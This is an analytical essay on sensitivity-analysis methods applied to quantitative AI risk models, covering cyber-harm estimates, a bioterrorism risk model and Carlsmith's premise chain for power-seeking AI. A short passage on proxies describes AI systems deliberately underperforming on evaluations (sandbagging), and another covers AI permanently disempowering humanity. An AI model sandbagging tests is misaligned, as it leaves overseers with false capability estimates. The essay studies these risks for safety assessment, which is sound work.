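Variance is only one description of a distribution. Emanuele Borgonovo, a decision scientist, proposed a measure that compares whole distributions, which Murray and colleagues also use for their cyber models. Draw the curve for the probable harm with every input uncertain. Then fix one input, draw the curve again, and measure the area between the two curves. Delta is half of that area, averaged over all the values that the input might take:

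δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the original curve and f(y | Xᵢ) is the curve once input i is known. Delta is 0 if learning the input would leave the distribution of the harm unchanged, and it cannot exceed 1. In the small example, delta is about 0.46 for damage, 0.14 for attempts, 0.09 for attackers and 0.05 for the chance of success. Learning the damage would, on average, move about 46% of the probability to different values of the harm.

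Delta has two advantages over the Sobol indices. It stays the same under monotonic transformations, such as taking logarithms (*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study*, 2024), so the choice between dollars and logarithms doesn't affect it. It also remains usable when the inputs depend on each other, which *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) gives as a reason for preferring it.

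But the deltas have no fixed sum. Here they sum to 0.74, which does not mean that interactions account for the other 0.26. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that measures of this kind have no equivalent of the decomposition that splits variance into separate effects and interactions. *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025) warns that the method can become unsuitable when each run of the model takes appreciable computing time or there are many inputs, but neither applies to a product of four numbers.

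A more serious drawback for risk models is that delta gives little weight to rare disasters. Suppose the small example also included a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that causes $100 billion of damage. Whether that event happens would account for about 96% of the variance in dollars, and the risk of it would add $100 million to the mean. But its delta would be only about 0.002, far below the delta for the chance of success, because 99.9% of the probability hardly moves, so ranking assumptions by delta would put the catastrophe last.

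### Shapley attribution

When inputs interact, the analyst has to decide how to divide their joint effect. Suppose that AI raises the number of attackers by 50% and doubles the attempts, raising the harm in the small example from $50 million to $150 million. If the attackers change first, the increase in attackers adds $25 million and the increase in attempts then adds $75 million. If the attempts change first, each increase adds $50 million. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. It assigns $37.5 million to the attackers and $62.5 million to the attempts, and the parts always add up to the whole change.

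Murray and colleagues avoid the dependence on order by working with logarithms, so each factor contributes the logarithm of its own increase regardless of the others. They divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, which gives 37% to the attackers and 63% to the attempts. Using absolute values matters if a factor falls. If AI also reduced the damage per success by 20%, the attackers would get 31%, the attempts 52% and the damage −17%. These percentages are shares of the total change, counting both increases and decreases, rather than of the net increase.

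This attribution explains a change, whereas Sobol indices and delta divide up uncertainty. Before that 20% fall, damage per success accounts for 0% of the rise, because AI did not affect it, but for 74% of the uncertainty in the harm on the logarithmic scale. So the finding that AI mainly increases the number of attempts does not mean that the number of attempts is the assumption to check.

Analysts can also apply the Shapley value to variance, and they call the results Shapley effects. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define them for a model with d inputs as

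Shᵢ = Σ [(d − |u| − 1)! |u|! / d!] × [c(u with i) − c(u)]

The sum runs over every group u of the other inputs, |u| is the number of inputs in the group, and c(u) is the fraction of the variance that knowing the whole group would explain. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of u come before input i. For the small example in dollars, the Shapley effects are 68% for damage, 20% for attempts, 8% for attackers and 3% for the chance of success, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. On the logarithmic scale they equal the Sobol indices, because there is no shared variance to divide among the inputs. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) recommends the extra work of computing Shapley effects only when first-order and total indices differ widely or the inputs depend on each other.

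Sobol indices are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose again that lucrative attacks attract more criminals, so that the logarithms of attackers and damage have a correlation of 0.5. The first-order index of attackers on the logarithmic scale rises from 7% to 39%, because the number of attackers now also gives information about the damage. Their total index drops to 4%, because the number of attackers adds less information once the damage is known. The first-order indices add up to 135%, so they can no longer be read as shares of the variance. The Shapley effects still add up to 100%, with 63% for damage and 21% for attackers.

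That 21% is a compromise between 39% and 4%, which are more direct answers to the two practical questions. A researcher who can study only the attackers should look at the 39%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) reports that Shapley effects also cannot distinguish interaction from dependence, and that they can give a positive share to a variable that has no effect on the output. If press coverage tracked the damage done by ransomware, for example, it would receive a share of the variance even though changing the coverage would not change the harm.

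### Importance measures for nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers use several measures of how much an event, such as the failure of a pump, matters to the total risk. PTC's manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* defines Fussell-Vesely importance as the fraction of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures including the event. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain, and risk reduction worth is the factor by which it would fall if the event were impossible. A report that Davis, Denning and Saltos helped to write for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommends risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding which parts must stay reliable. Suppose a reactor core suffers damage if two pumps both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100, or if one valve fails, with a probability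 of 1 in 100,000. Each pump has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 91% and the valve 9%, but the risk achievement worth is about 91 for a pump and about 9,100 for the valve, because nothing backs up the valve. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* warns that the measures give different insights. In the invented example of Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, which had a 5% chance of being false, the claim being false would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 60% and a risk achievement worth of about 12. Both measures usually treat the other probabilities in the model as known, so they have the same limitation as one-at-a-time analysis.

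### Switching values

An input can greatly affect an estimate without affecting what anyone should do. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the choice between three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. Some geological factors may greatly affect the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years but not change which site is best. Others may affect that probability less but be more likely to change the choice.

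Suppose that a safeguard in the small example costs $60 million a year and halves the harm. The mean harm is $188 million a year, so the safeguard prevents $94 million a year on average and is worth buying, with a net gain of $34 million. The recommendation changes if the mean harm falls below $120 million, where the harm prevented equals the safeguard's cost. This threshold is called the switching value.

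HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing proposals, requires officials to calculate switching values at least for the option they prefer. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million and a net value to society of £582,000. The initial cost could rise by 29%, to £2,582,000, before the project stopped being worthwhile. A 20% increase in equipment costs takes £75,000 off the net value. At that rate, equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to change the decision, so the initial cost deserves more scrutiny.

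The safeguard also has a switching value for each input. For instance, if we learned that there were fewer than 70 attackers while the other three inputs remained uncertain, the mean harm would fall below $120 million and the safeguard would no longer be worth its price.

| Input | Median | Switching value | Chance that the true value is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.7 million | 65% |
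| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 8 | 37% |
| Attackers | 100 | 70 | 20% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 3.3% | 5% |

In the first row, the safeguard is worth buying even though the true damage is probably too low to justify its cost. This is because the distribution of damage has a long upper tail, where the safeguard saves enough to make up for all the years in which it is a waste.

A switching value needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody trusts the ranges. A critic who believes that there are only 40 attackers can see that this would change the decision. But a switching value does not show how likely the switch is. It also changes only one input at a time. Setting attackers to 80 or attempts to 9 would not change the recommendation, but doing both would reverse it.

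### The value of learning an input

Value of information combines the chance of changing a decision with what the change would be worth. Straub and colleagues write it as the expected gain from learning input i before choosing:

Vᵢ = E[ maxₐ E[u(a) | Xᵢ] ] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here a is a possible action, and u(a) is its utility, or how good its result is for the decision-maker. In this case, u(a) is minus the sum of the harm and any money spent on the safeguard. The left-hand term is the expected utility if the decision-maker learns the input before choosing. The right-hand term is the expected utility of the best choice available today.

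There is a 35% chance that the true value for damage is above $1.7 million. In that case the decision-maker buys the safeguard, as they would have done anyway, so the information is worth nothing. There is a 65% chance that the true value is below $1.7 million. The decision-maker then keeps the $60 million and accepts the extra harm, which leaves them about $38 million better off on average. Multiplying 65% by $38 million gives the value of the information, about $24 million a year.

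| Input | Chance of a changed decision | Average gain when it changes | Value of learning the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 65% | $38 million | $24 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 37% | $20 million | $7 million |
| Attackers | 20% | $12 million | $2 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | $6 million | $0.3 million |

Learning all four would be worth $29 million, less than the $34 million total of their separate values, because the same bad purchase can be avoided only once. In other problems the joint value exceeds the sum, for instance when no single discovery would be enough to change the decision.

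The ranking matches the one by variance, but the match depends on the safeguard's price. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year instead of $60 million, the switching value would be a mean harm of $10 million, and almost no finding about the damage would make the safeguard a bad purchase. Learning the damage would be worth about $160,000 a year, roughly 150 times less than before, even though the damage would still account for 74% of the variance.

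The decision can also depend on an assumption that isn't in the estimate. The safeguard is worth $60 million only if it removes at least 32% of the harm, and nobody has checked the assumption that it removes half. Suppose it is equally likely to remove 20% or 80%. The average is still 50%, so the recommendation doesn't change, but finding out beforehand which is true would be worth about $11 million. That is more than it would be worth to learn the number of attempts, the number of attackers or the chance of success. A sensitivity analysis of the harm without the safeguard would miss this, whatever measures it used.

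A worked example from Straub and colleagues illustrates a similar point. A planner chooses between three protection systems, for example against floods, that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million and leave expected losses of €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million. The middle system is recommended because it has the lowest total. But learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, at €459,000, because the planner could save €2 million if it turned out to be strong enough. This is true even though its strength has no effect on the estimated losses under the recommended system. Learning the strength of the recommended system is worth only €81,000.

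In that example, the value of information also differs from the chance that it would change the decision. Learning the parameter that governs the typical load on the system would change the choice 37% of the time, and learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it 36% of the time, but learning the load parameter is worth only €336,000. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (2015), which deals with cost-effectiveness studies, warns that probabilities alone can "dramatically overstate decision sensitivity". Many changed decisions are switches between options that are almost equally good.

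Variance shares match the value of information in one case, where the decision-maker must choose a number, such as a system's capacity, and the penalty for missing the true requirement grows with the square of the error. An input's first-order Sobol index then equals the value of learning that input divided by the value of learning all the inputs. Ranking inputs by variance therefore amounts to assuming that kind of decision. It suits someone who wants to publish an accurate estimate better than someone who must decide whether to release a product.

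Researchers disagree about how easy the value of information is to use. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) calls it the most powerful method of sensitivity analysis because it expresses importance in the units of the problem. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) finds it straightforward to interpret, unlike other measures. The 2015 review finds it hard to interpret because, unlike a share, it has no upper limit. Both views seem reasonable, since "$24 million a year" means more to a budget holder than "74% of the log variance", but the budget holder can't interpret it without knowing the safeguard, price and alternative used to calculate it.

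The figure is also the most that research could be worth, because real studies reduce uncertainty without removing it. Straub and colleagues calculate the value of collecting a limited number of load measurements. This value rises towards the €336,000 for perfect knowledge as the number of measurements grows. Knowing the highest future load in advance would be worth €1.88 million to the planner, but Straub and colleagues leave it out of the ranking because the load is random and no study can reduce that uncertainty. The inputs in the small example are unknown averages, which better data could in principle determine.

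Applying the method to a catastrophe requires assigning it a utility, and people who agree on the probabilities may disagree on the utility. For the Swiss sites, Straub and colleagues define utility as minus the probability that erosion exposes the waste, which lets them rank the uncertain factors without putting a price on the accident. The resulting values are in units of probability, though, so they cannot show whether a geological survey is worth its cost.

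## What drives the estimates in published AI risk models

As a rule of thumb, a few inputs dominate a model's estimates, and this is easiest to see in a large model. CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that informed British policy in the spring of 2020, has 940 inputs, and a later sensitivity study found that a handful of them accounted for most of the variance in its predictions. AI risk models are far smaller, partly because their builders remove unimportant inputs in advance. Murray and colleagues, for example, did not ask experts how AI would affect any attack step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, because AI could raise that success rate by a factor of at most 1.18 before it reached 100%. Once the unimportant inputs have been removed, several of those that remain tend to matter.

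### Uncertainty in the nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues calculated the harm in each of their nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI. The middle level represents the best systems of late 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The highest level, hypothetical at the time, represents AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

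For each scenario and level, they calculated Borgonovo's delta for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They found that knowing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total harm, and took this to mean that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

The reason given isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the small example with 100 attackers, the harm would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.9 either way even if we knew the damage per success. Yet the delta for damage is about nine times the delta for the chance of success. So the inputs can be very unequal even when no single one explains all the uncertainty.

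Taking all the values in a simulation round from one expert also pushes the deltas closer together, because each value gives a clue about which expert supplied the others. For example, one expert might be certain that there are 100 attackers and $1 million of damage per success, and another that there are 101 attackers and $10 million. Anyone who learns that there are 101 attackers then also knows that the damage is $10 million. Delta is therefore 0.5 for both inputs, although the experts hardly disagree about the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues' experts gave ranges rather than exact values, so the effect on their results must be weaker, but it works in the same direction.

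The ranking also depends on how the modellers group their inputs. For an attack with nine steps, an expert might know the chance of each step to within a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of the whole attack is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. If the expert is consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, the factor is about 5. None of the steps would rank high if listed separately, but their product could rank at or near the top, alongside the damage estimate.

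There is some evidence that the factors are unequal in the one scenario that human experts estimated, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may simply reflect the 100% ceiling on probabilities. Even so, someone with a limited research budget would probably learn more from studying the quantities.

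### What AI changes, and the negative values

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in harm among the four factors. No factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one scenario could be irrelevant in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimators thought that more attempts would increase criminals' risk of detection, and that many gangs would lack the infrastructure.

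Those estimators were mostly language models, since human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios. This matters for interpreting the strangest results, the negative attributions. In four scenarios (data breaches, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, and state espionage), at least one factor fell when attackers gained access to AI. In the espionage scenario, all four fell at the late-2025 level. Because the factors are multiplied together, small declines compound. If each of four factors falls by 10%, the harm falls by 34%.

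Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts sometimes wrote that current AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down, which is at least possible for a skilled intelligence service in 2025. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline ranges they were shown, which lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change.

In the small example, that second effect can be large. Suppose an estimator thinks that AI raises the median damage per success from $1 million to $1.5 million, but gives a factor of 3 instead of 10. The mean then falls from about $2.7 million to about $1.9 million, so the attribution shows a 30% fall even though the estimator expects the median successful attack to do 50% more damage.

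So a negative value may come from the width of an estimator's range rather than from any effect of AI. A positive value could be too small for the same reason. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but the declines remained in the published results.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. A ranking can be more reliable than a total, because an error that affects every item equally leaves the order unchanged. But the narrow ranges lower the mean most where the baseline was most skewed, so they can change the ranking too.

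In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI uses a historical example to argue for publishing early results. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety, and in 1979 it partly rejected the findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 unfolded through such minor events. A single accident is weak evidence that a model's ranking of risks can be right when its estimate of total risk is wrong, but it illustrates how a ranking can direct attention to neglected risks.

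### Which steps of an attack matter

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step of the attack, so Murray and colleagues also divided its increase among the steps. Five kinds of step had more influence than the rest: running malicious code, causing the final damage, getting into the network, moving between machines (lateral movement) and gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation). Their summary lists only the first three. The pattern varied between scenarios. At the late-2025 level, getting into the network was among the most important steps in many of them, but its contribution was negative in others.

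The results for the scenario with human experts are easier to interpret. SaferAI ranked the steps in that scenario by how much each one holds attackers back, measured as its share of the total "surprisal". A step's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. No single step dominates in the baseline ransomware model described earlier, where the overall chance of success is 6.4%. The hardest step, with a 50% chance, accounts for about 25% of the surprisal, and a step with a 90% chance accounts for about 4%.

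The ranking of obstacles changed as AI improved. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines was the bigger obstacle, because most of AI's help was with gaining administrator rights. At the highest AI level, the help was spread more evenly, and getting in, which had been the second-largest obstacle, became relatively less important. A firm that chose its defences from the late-2025 ranking could be protecting the wrong step by the time AI reached the next level.

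These shares also limit how much AI can increase the harm by making steps more likely to succeed. Making the hardest step certain would double the overall chance of success, from 6.4% to 12.8%, and making every step certain would multiply it by about 16. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are not limited in this way. In a model where AI raises the harm a hundredfold, much of the increase would have to come from those three.

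### Changing the evidence that goes in

Analysts can also vary the evidence the experts use to infer the factors. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. The benchmark scores are the root nodes, meaning that no other quantity points to them.

Varying the probability of a root node shows how much the estimate depends on it. Suppose that a phishing attack succeeds 8% of the time if AI can write convincing messages and 3% of the time if it can't. If an analyst thinks the two cases are equally likely, the estimate is 5.5%. Moving the probability that AI can write convincing messages from 0 to 100% moves the estimate from 3% to 8%. If 3% and 8% are on the same side of a regulator's threshold, better evidence about the AI's writing would not change the decision.

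Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for setting limits on cyber risk. They criticise existing thresholds for depending on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They use AI-assisted phishing to illustrate how an analyst could break qualitative findings into measurable variables and recombine them into a risk estimate. They present this as a practical way to develop a threshold and do not propose a definitive one.

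SaferAI varied the root nodes in its model, using the human experts' estimates, and found that the ransomware risk was much more sensitive to the BountyBench score than to the Cybench score. SaferAI thinks this is probably because BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic, so experts learn more about real attacks when an AI solves them. Murray and colleagues also mention that the five tasks they took from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty than the five from Cybench. In that case the result mostly reflects the choice of tasks, whereas the first explanation would be a reason for evaluators to build more benchmarks like BountyBench.

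In both cases the test assumes a link between benchmark and harm, so varying the scores cannot show whether that link is real.

### An estimate of biological risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them plan. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records then gave their own estimates.

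| | Baseline | With AI's help, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

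The brackets show 90% intervals. Righetti attributes their width to two inputs, the willingness of trained biologists to attempt such an attack and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. A rough check applies the logarithmic method from the small example to the published baseline ranges. The yearly chance of an attack runs from 0.1% to 8%, the chance that it becomes an epidemic from 10% to 40%, and the number of deaths from 100,000 to 10 million. If these inputs are treated as independent and lognormal, the number of deaths accounts for about 50% of the variance, the chance of an attack for about 45% and the chance of an epidemic for about 5%.

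The 50% overstates how much research into epidemics could help. The range for deaths comes mostly from differences between past epidemics, and no study can establish in advance how deadly a particular epidemic will be. Research could narrow the uncertainty about the average. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. If the uncertainty about the average runs from 0.4 million to 4.5 million, the chance of an attack accounts for about 70% of the variance and the average number of deaths for little more than 20%.

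Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for whether the virus would spread and for people's willingness to attack, which is also a main source of uncertainty.

The 5% for the chance of an epidemic may be too low. Righetti's 20% is the rounded product of three judgements, the first of which is a 40% chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic. When experts and forecasters answered a similar question in a larger survey, their answers formed two clusters, one much higher than the other. If the lower cluster is right, the risk in this model is close to zero, and if the higher one is right, it is 2.5 times Righetti's estimate. A range of 10% to 40% represents neither group. Righetti gave the survey little weight because some respondents had misunderstood the question.

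### Which input carries the effect of AI

In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are graduates, whom Righetti assumes to be much less likely than laboratory biologists to attempt an attack. With Righetti's central values, laboratory biologists account for roughly three-quarters of the chance of an attack in the baseline and about a fifth in the AI scenario. The most important assumption is therefore biologists' willingness to attack in the baseline and graduates' willingness in the AI scenario.

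Righetti also assumes that graduates and people without such training become twice as willing to try once AI makes success more likely. Without this assumption, the same central values give a fourfold rise rather than a sevenfold one. The doubling is plausible, but it is a judgement about how people would react to AI that works better than it does in the scenario's baseline. A laboratory test of the AI would not check it.

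Righetti varied two inputs for graduates, their laboratory success and their willingness. Raising success to 10% left the expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising willingness to one person in a million left them below 33,000. Doing both took them above 100,000. Graduates account for about 400 of the 2,000 baseline deaths. Raising their success tenfold adds 3,600 deaths, and raising their willingness 33-fold adds about 13,000. Doing both multiplies the 400 by about 330 and adds more than 130,000. An analyst who changed one input at a time would miss most of this increase. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

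Righetti compares the increase of 12,000 deaths a year with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". The estimate could be several times too high and still meet that definition. For the increase to fall below 1,000, the average epidemic would have to kill about 200,000 people instead of 2.5 million, which is lower than any of the averages above, or the chance of an attack would have to be twelve times lower, slightly below the bottom of Righetti's range. Neither change is likely alone, but a fourfold fall in one and a threefold fall in the other would be enough.

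The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before answering and may have anchored on it. Individual reviewers disagreed so strongly about some inputs that their 90% ranges did not overlap. The biggest gap between Righetti and the median subject expert was over how much AI would increase the number of capable people. The expert expected a rise from 75,000 to 350,000, and Righetti expected a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

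The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a separate, larger survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, although the survey covered all human-caused epidemics and Righetti's estimate covered only those caused by individuals and very small groups.

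Conditional forecasts like these can show which questions are worth answering. If AI has a 50% chance of reaching the capabilities in question, the overall forecast is 0.9%, and learning whether it will reach them moves the forecast up or down by 0.6 percentage points. If the chance is only 5%, the forecast is 0.36%, and the answer will most likely move it by 0.06 points. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "conditional trees" to rank questions by how far the answers would move forecasts.

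*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adapts Murray and colleagues' formula to biological attacks. It calls the chance of success "the critical parameter" for setting limits because it relates directly to the outcome, evaluators can in principle measure it step by step, and AI affects it most immediately. These are good reasons to build a threshold around the chance of success, but they don't come from a sensitivity analysis. The paper gives no values for the frequency of attacks or the harm, so readers can't use it to calculate which of the three factors matters most.

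The paper also notes that even large gains in the steps that depend on information may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical steps remain very difficult. That is true in absolute terms. If the chance of completing the information steps rises from 20% to 100% and the chance of completing the physical steps stays at 0.1%, the overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. But the expected harm still rises fivefold, as it would if the physical steps were easy. A regulator with a limit on expected deaths can't ignore that increase if the possible death toll is in the millions.

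### The chain of premises for existential risk

The best-known numerical argument about AI and human extinction or permanent loss of control is older than all these models. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it, and got about 5%. The right-hand column applies the surprisal measure to his numbers.

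| Premise | Probability | Share of surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% | 15% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 8% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 31% |
| Some of it seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 15% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 31% |
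| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 2% |

The two premises at 40% account for most of the improbability, so Carlsmith's estimate would rise most if better evidence raised one of them towards certainty. People may disagree more about other premises. The funder Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. They largely agreed on the last premise, but their answers to the first were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%. Some reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept the division into six premises, an objection that varying Carlsmith's numbers would not address. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

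In "Dissolving" AI Risk (2022), a writer using the name Froolow replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range and found that the estimated risk went down. A 2023 version of Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, built with the modelling software Analytica, shows why. Widening the ranges lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean.

Two premises are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose each premise independently has a probability of 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both premises had been put at 50%. The mean is the right estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, because being unsure whether its probability is 1% or 81% is not a reason to be confident that it won't happen.

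The direction of the effect also depends on how the argument is framed. Suppose that catastrophe happens unless two safeguards both work, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%, although the mean risk is 75%. Wider ranges would raise the median risk further. When a report gives the median, whether uncertainty raises or lowers the result therefore depends on a structural assumption about whether disaster needs several things to go wrong or survival needs several things to go right.

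### Drivers that are not in the model

A critic in the comments on SaferAI's post argues that most of the uncertainty may not come from the inputs, and that the first concern should be whether the model includes every consideration that could massively change the total. Besides the reactions of attackers and defenders, which SaferAI's models hold fixed, the critic mentions that attackers run out of easy victims and that governments or AI companies may intervene if damage becomes very high. The critic would rather ask cybersecurity experts directly for the total damage, since they can take all of this into account at once.

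SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may be imagining different scenarios. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from. On the omissions, SaferAI agreed that the fixed nature of its models is probably their biggest drawback. It could represent some dependencies, such as the one between profits and the number of attacks, but experts would then have to estimate more quantities, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

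The argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions did not persuade the critic. The critic argued that if experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and asking them only about the inputs hides that disagreement. This seems right when the experts have the same scenario in mind, but SaferAI replies that they often don't, even for narrow questions.

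Comparing the two methods would test both. If experts' direct estimates of the total were ten times the product of their own estimates for the four factors, something outside those factors would deserve more attention than any of them. SaferAI says it would like to make this comparison but has not had the time, or the money to pay enough experts.

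## Generic, borrowed and guessed values

SaferAI relies on experts' estimates because hardly anyone has measured the quantities in its models. Sensitivity analysis uses the width of each input's range but not its source, so a range calculated from 1,000 police records and a range that somebody guessed have the same effect if they are equally wide.

An input is unverified if nobody has checked it against evidence about the exact quantity and setting being modeled. An unverified input may still be right, and even a careful estimate can be unverified.

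### Six kinds of value

| Kind of value | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Observing the quantity itself in the setting that the model describes | The share of Cybench puzzles that an AI system solved |
| Generic, or borrowed | A broader or different class of cases | The failure rate of pumps at all nuclear plants, used for one plant |
| Proxy | Measuring something related | A Cybench score, used to judge how much an AI system would help criminals break into firms |
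| Expert's estimate | The judgement of someone who knows the field | How many ransomware gangs there would be if AI could solve every Cybench puzzle |
| Simulated expert's estimate | A language model prompted to answer as a specialist | The same number of gangs, from a model playing a security consultant |
| Placeholder | A value that lets the calculation run | Zero for every route to a successful attack that the model leaves out |

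Whether a number is a measured value or a proxy depends on its use. The best AI of late 2025 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, which is a measured value for its performance on those puzzles but a proxy for how useful it would be to a gang. Murray and colleagues took the Cybench score from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the BountyBench score from OpenAI's o3, so the "AI of late 2025" in their models combines two products. This is reasonable for criminals who can use both.

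A proxy can also be wrong because the test was poor. Evaluators may not try hard enough to bring out what an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe this as a shared cause of underestimation in all their models. They expect that if they added the probability of such a failure to the models, its influence would outweigh that of every other parameter. If there is a 20% chance that the tests missed something, and the harm is then five times higher, the expected harm rises by 80% in each of the nine models, and adding the models together does not average out the error.

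Placeholders are easy to miss because they are often 0 or 100% and have no range. Engineers normally add a "leak" term to this type of model, a small probability that the event happens through a route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero for simplicity. They also use a placeholder of 100% for the probability that criminals get past an AI system's safeguards. In their model of criminals who steal and sell passwords, they worked out the theft in detail but made rough assumptions about how often buyers use the passwords in a successful attack and what those attacks cost, though the attacks account for a significant part of the harm.

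The table is not ranked from best to worst. An old measurement can be less accurate than a specialist's current estimate.

### What data were missing

Murray and colleagues describe gaps in the data they wanted for the world without AI. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about successful attacks. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputation, and they can only report attacks they noticed. There are few data on how often each step of an attack succeeds for different types of attacker and defender, how many criminal groups exist, or how many attacks each group launches. Sources sometimes give very different values for the same statistic. Many of the figures cover the two or three years before criminals used AI widely, so they were already somewhat old.

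Without data on failed attacks, a baseline estimate of harm can be right even if the number of attempts and the chance of success are both wrong. Suppose that in the small example with 100 attackers, investigators know only that 50 attacks succeed each year. That fits 1,000 attempts with a 5% chance of success, or 500 attempts with a 10% chance. The yearly harm is the same either way, but if AI made every attempt succeed, the harm would rise twentyfold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

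Some threats have no baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero. Multiplying them by any factor for AI's help still gives zero, so the modeller has to invent the absolute numbers.

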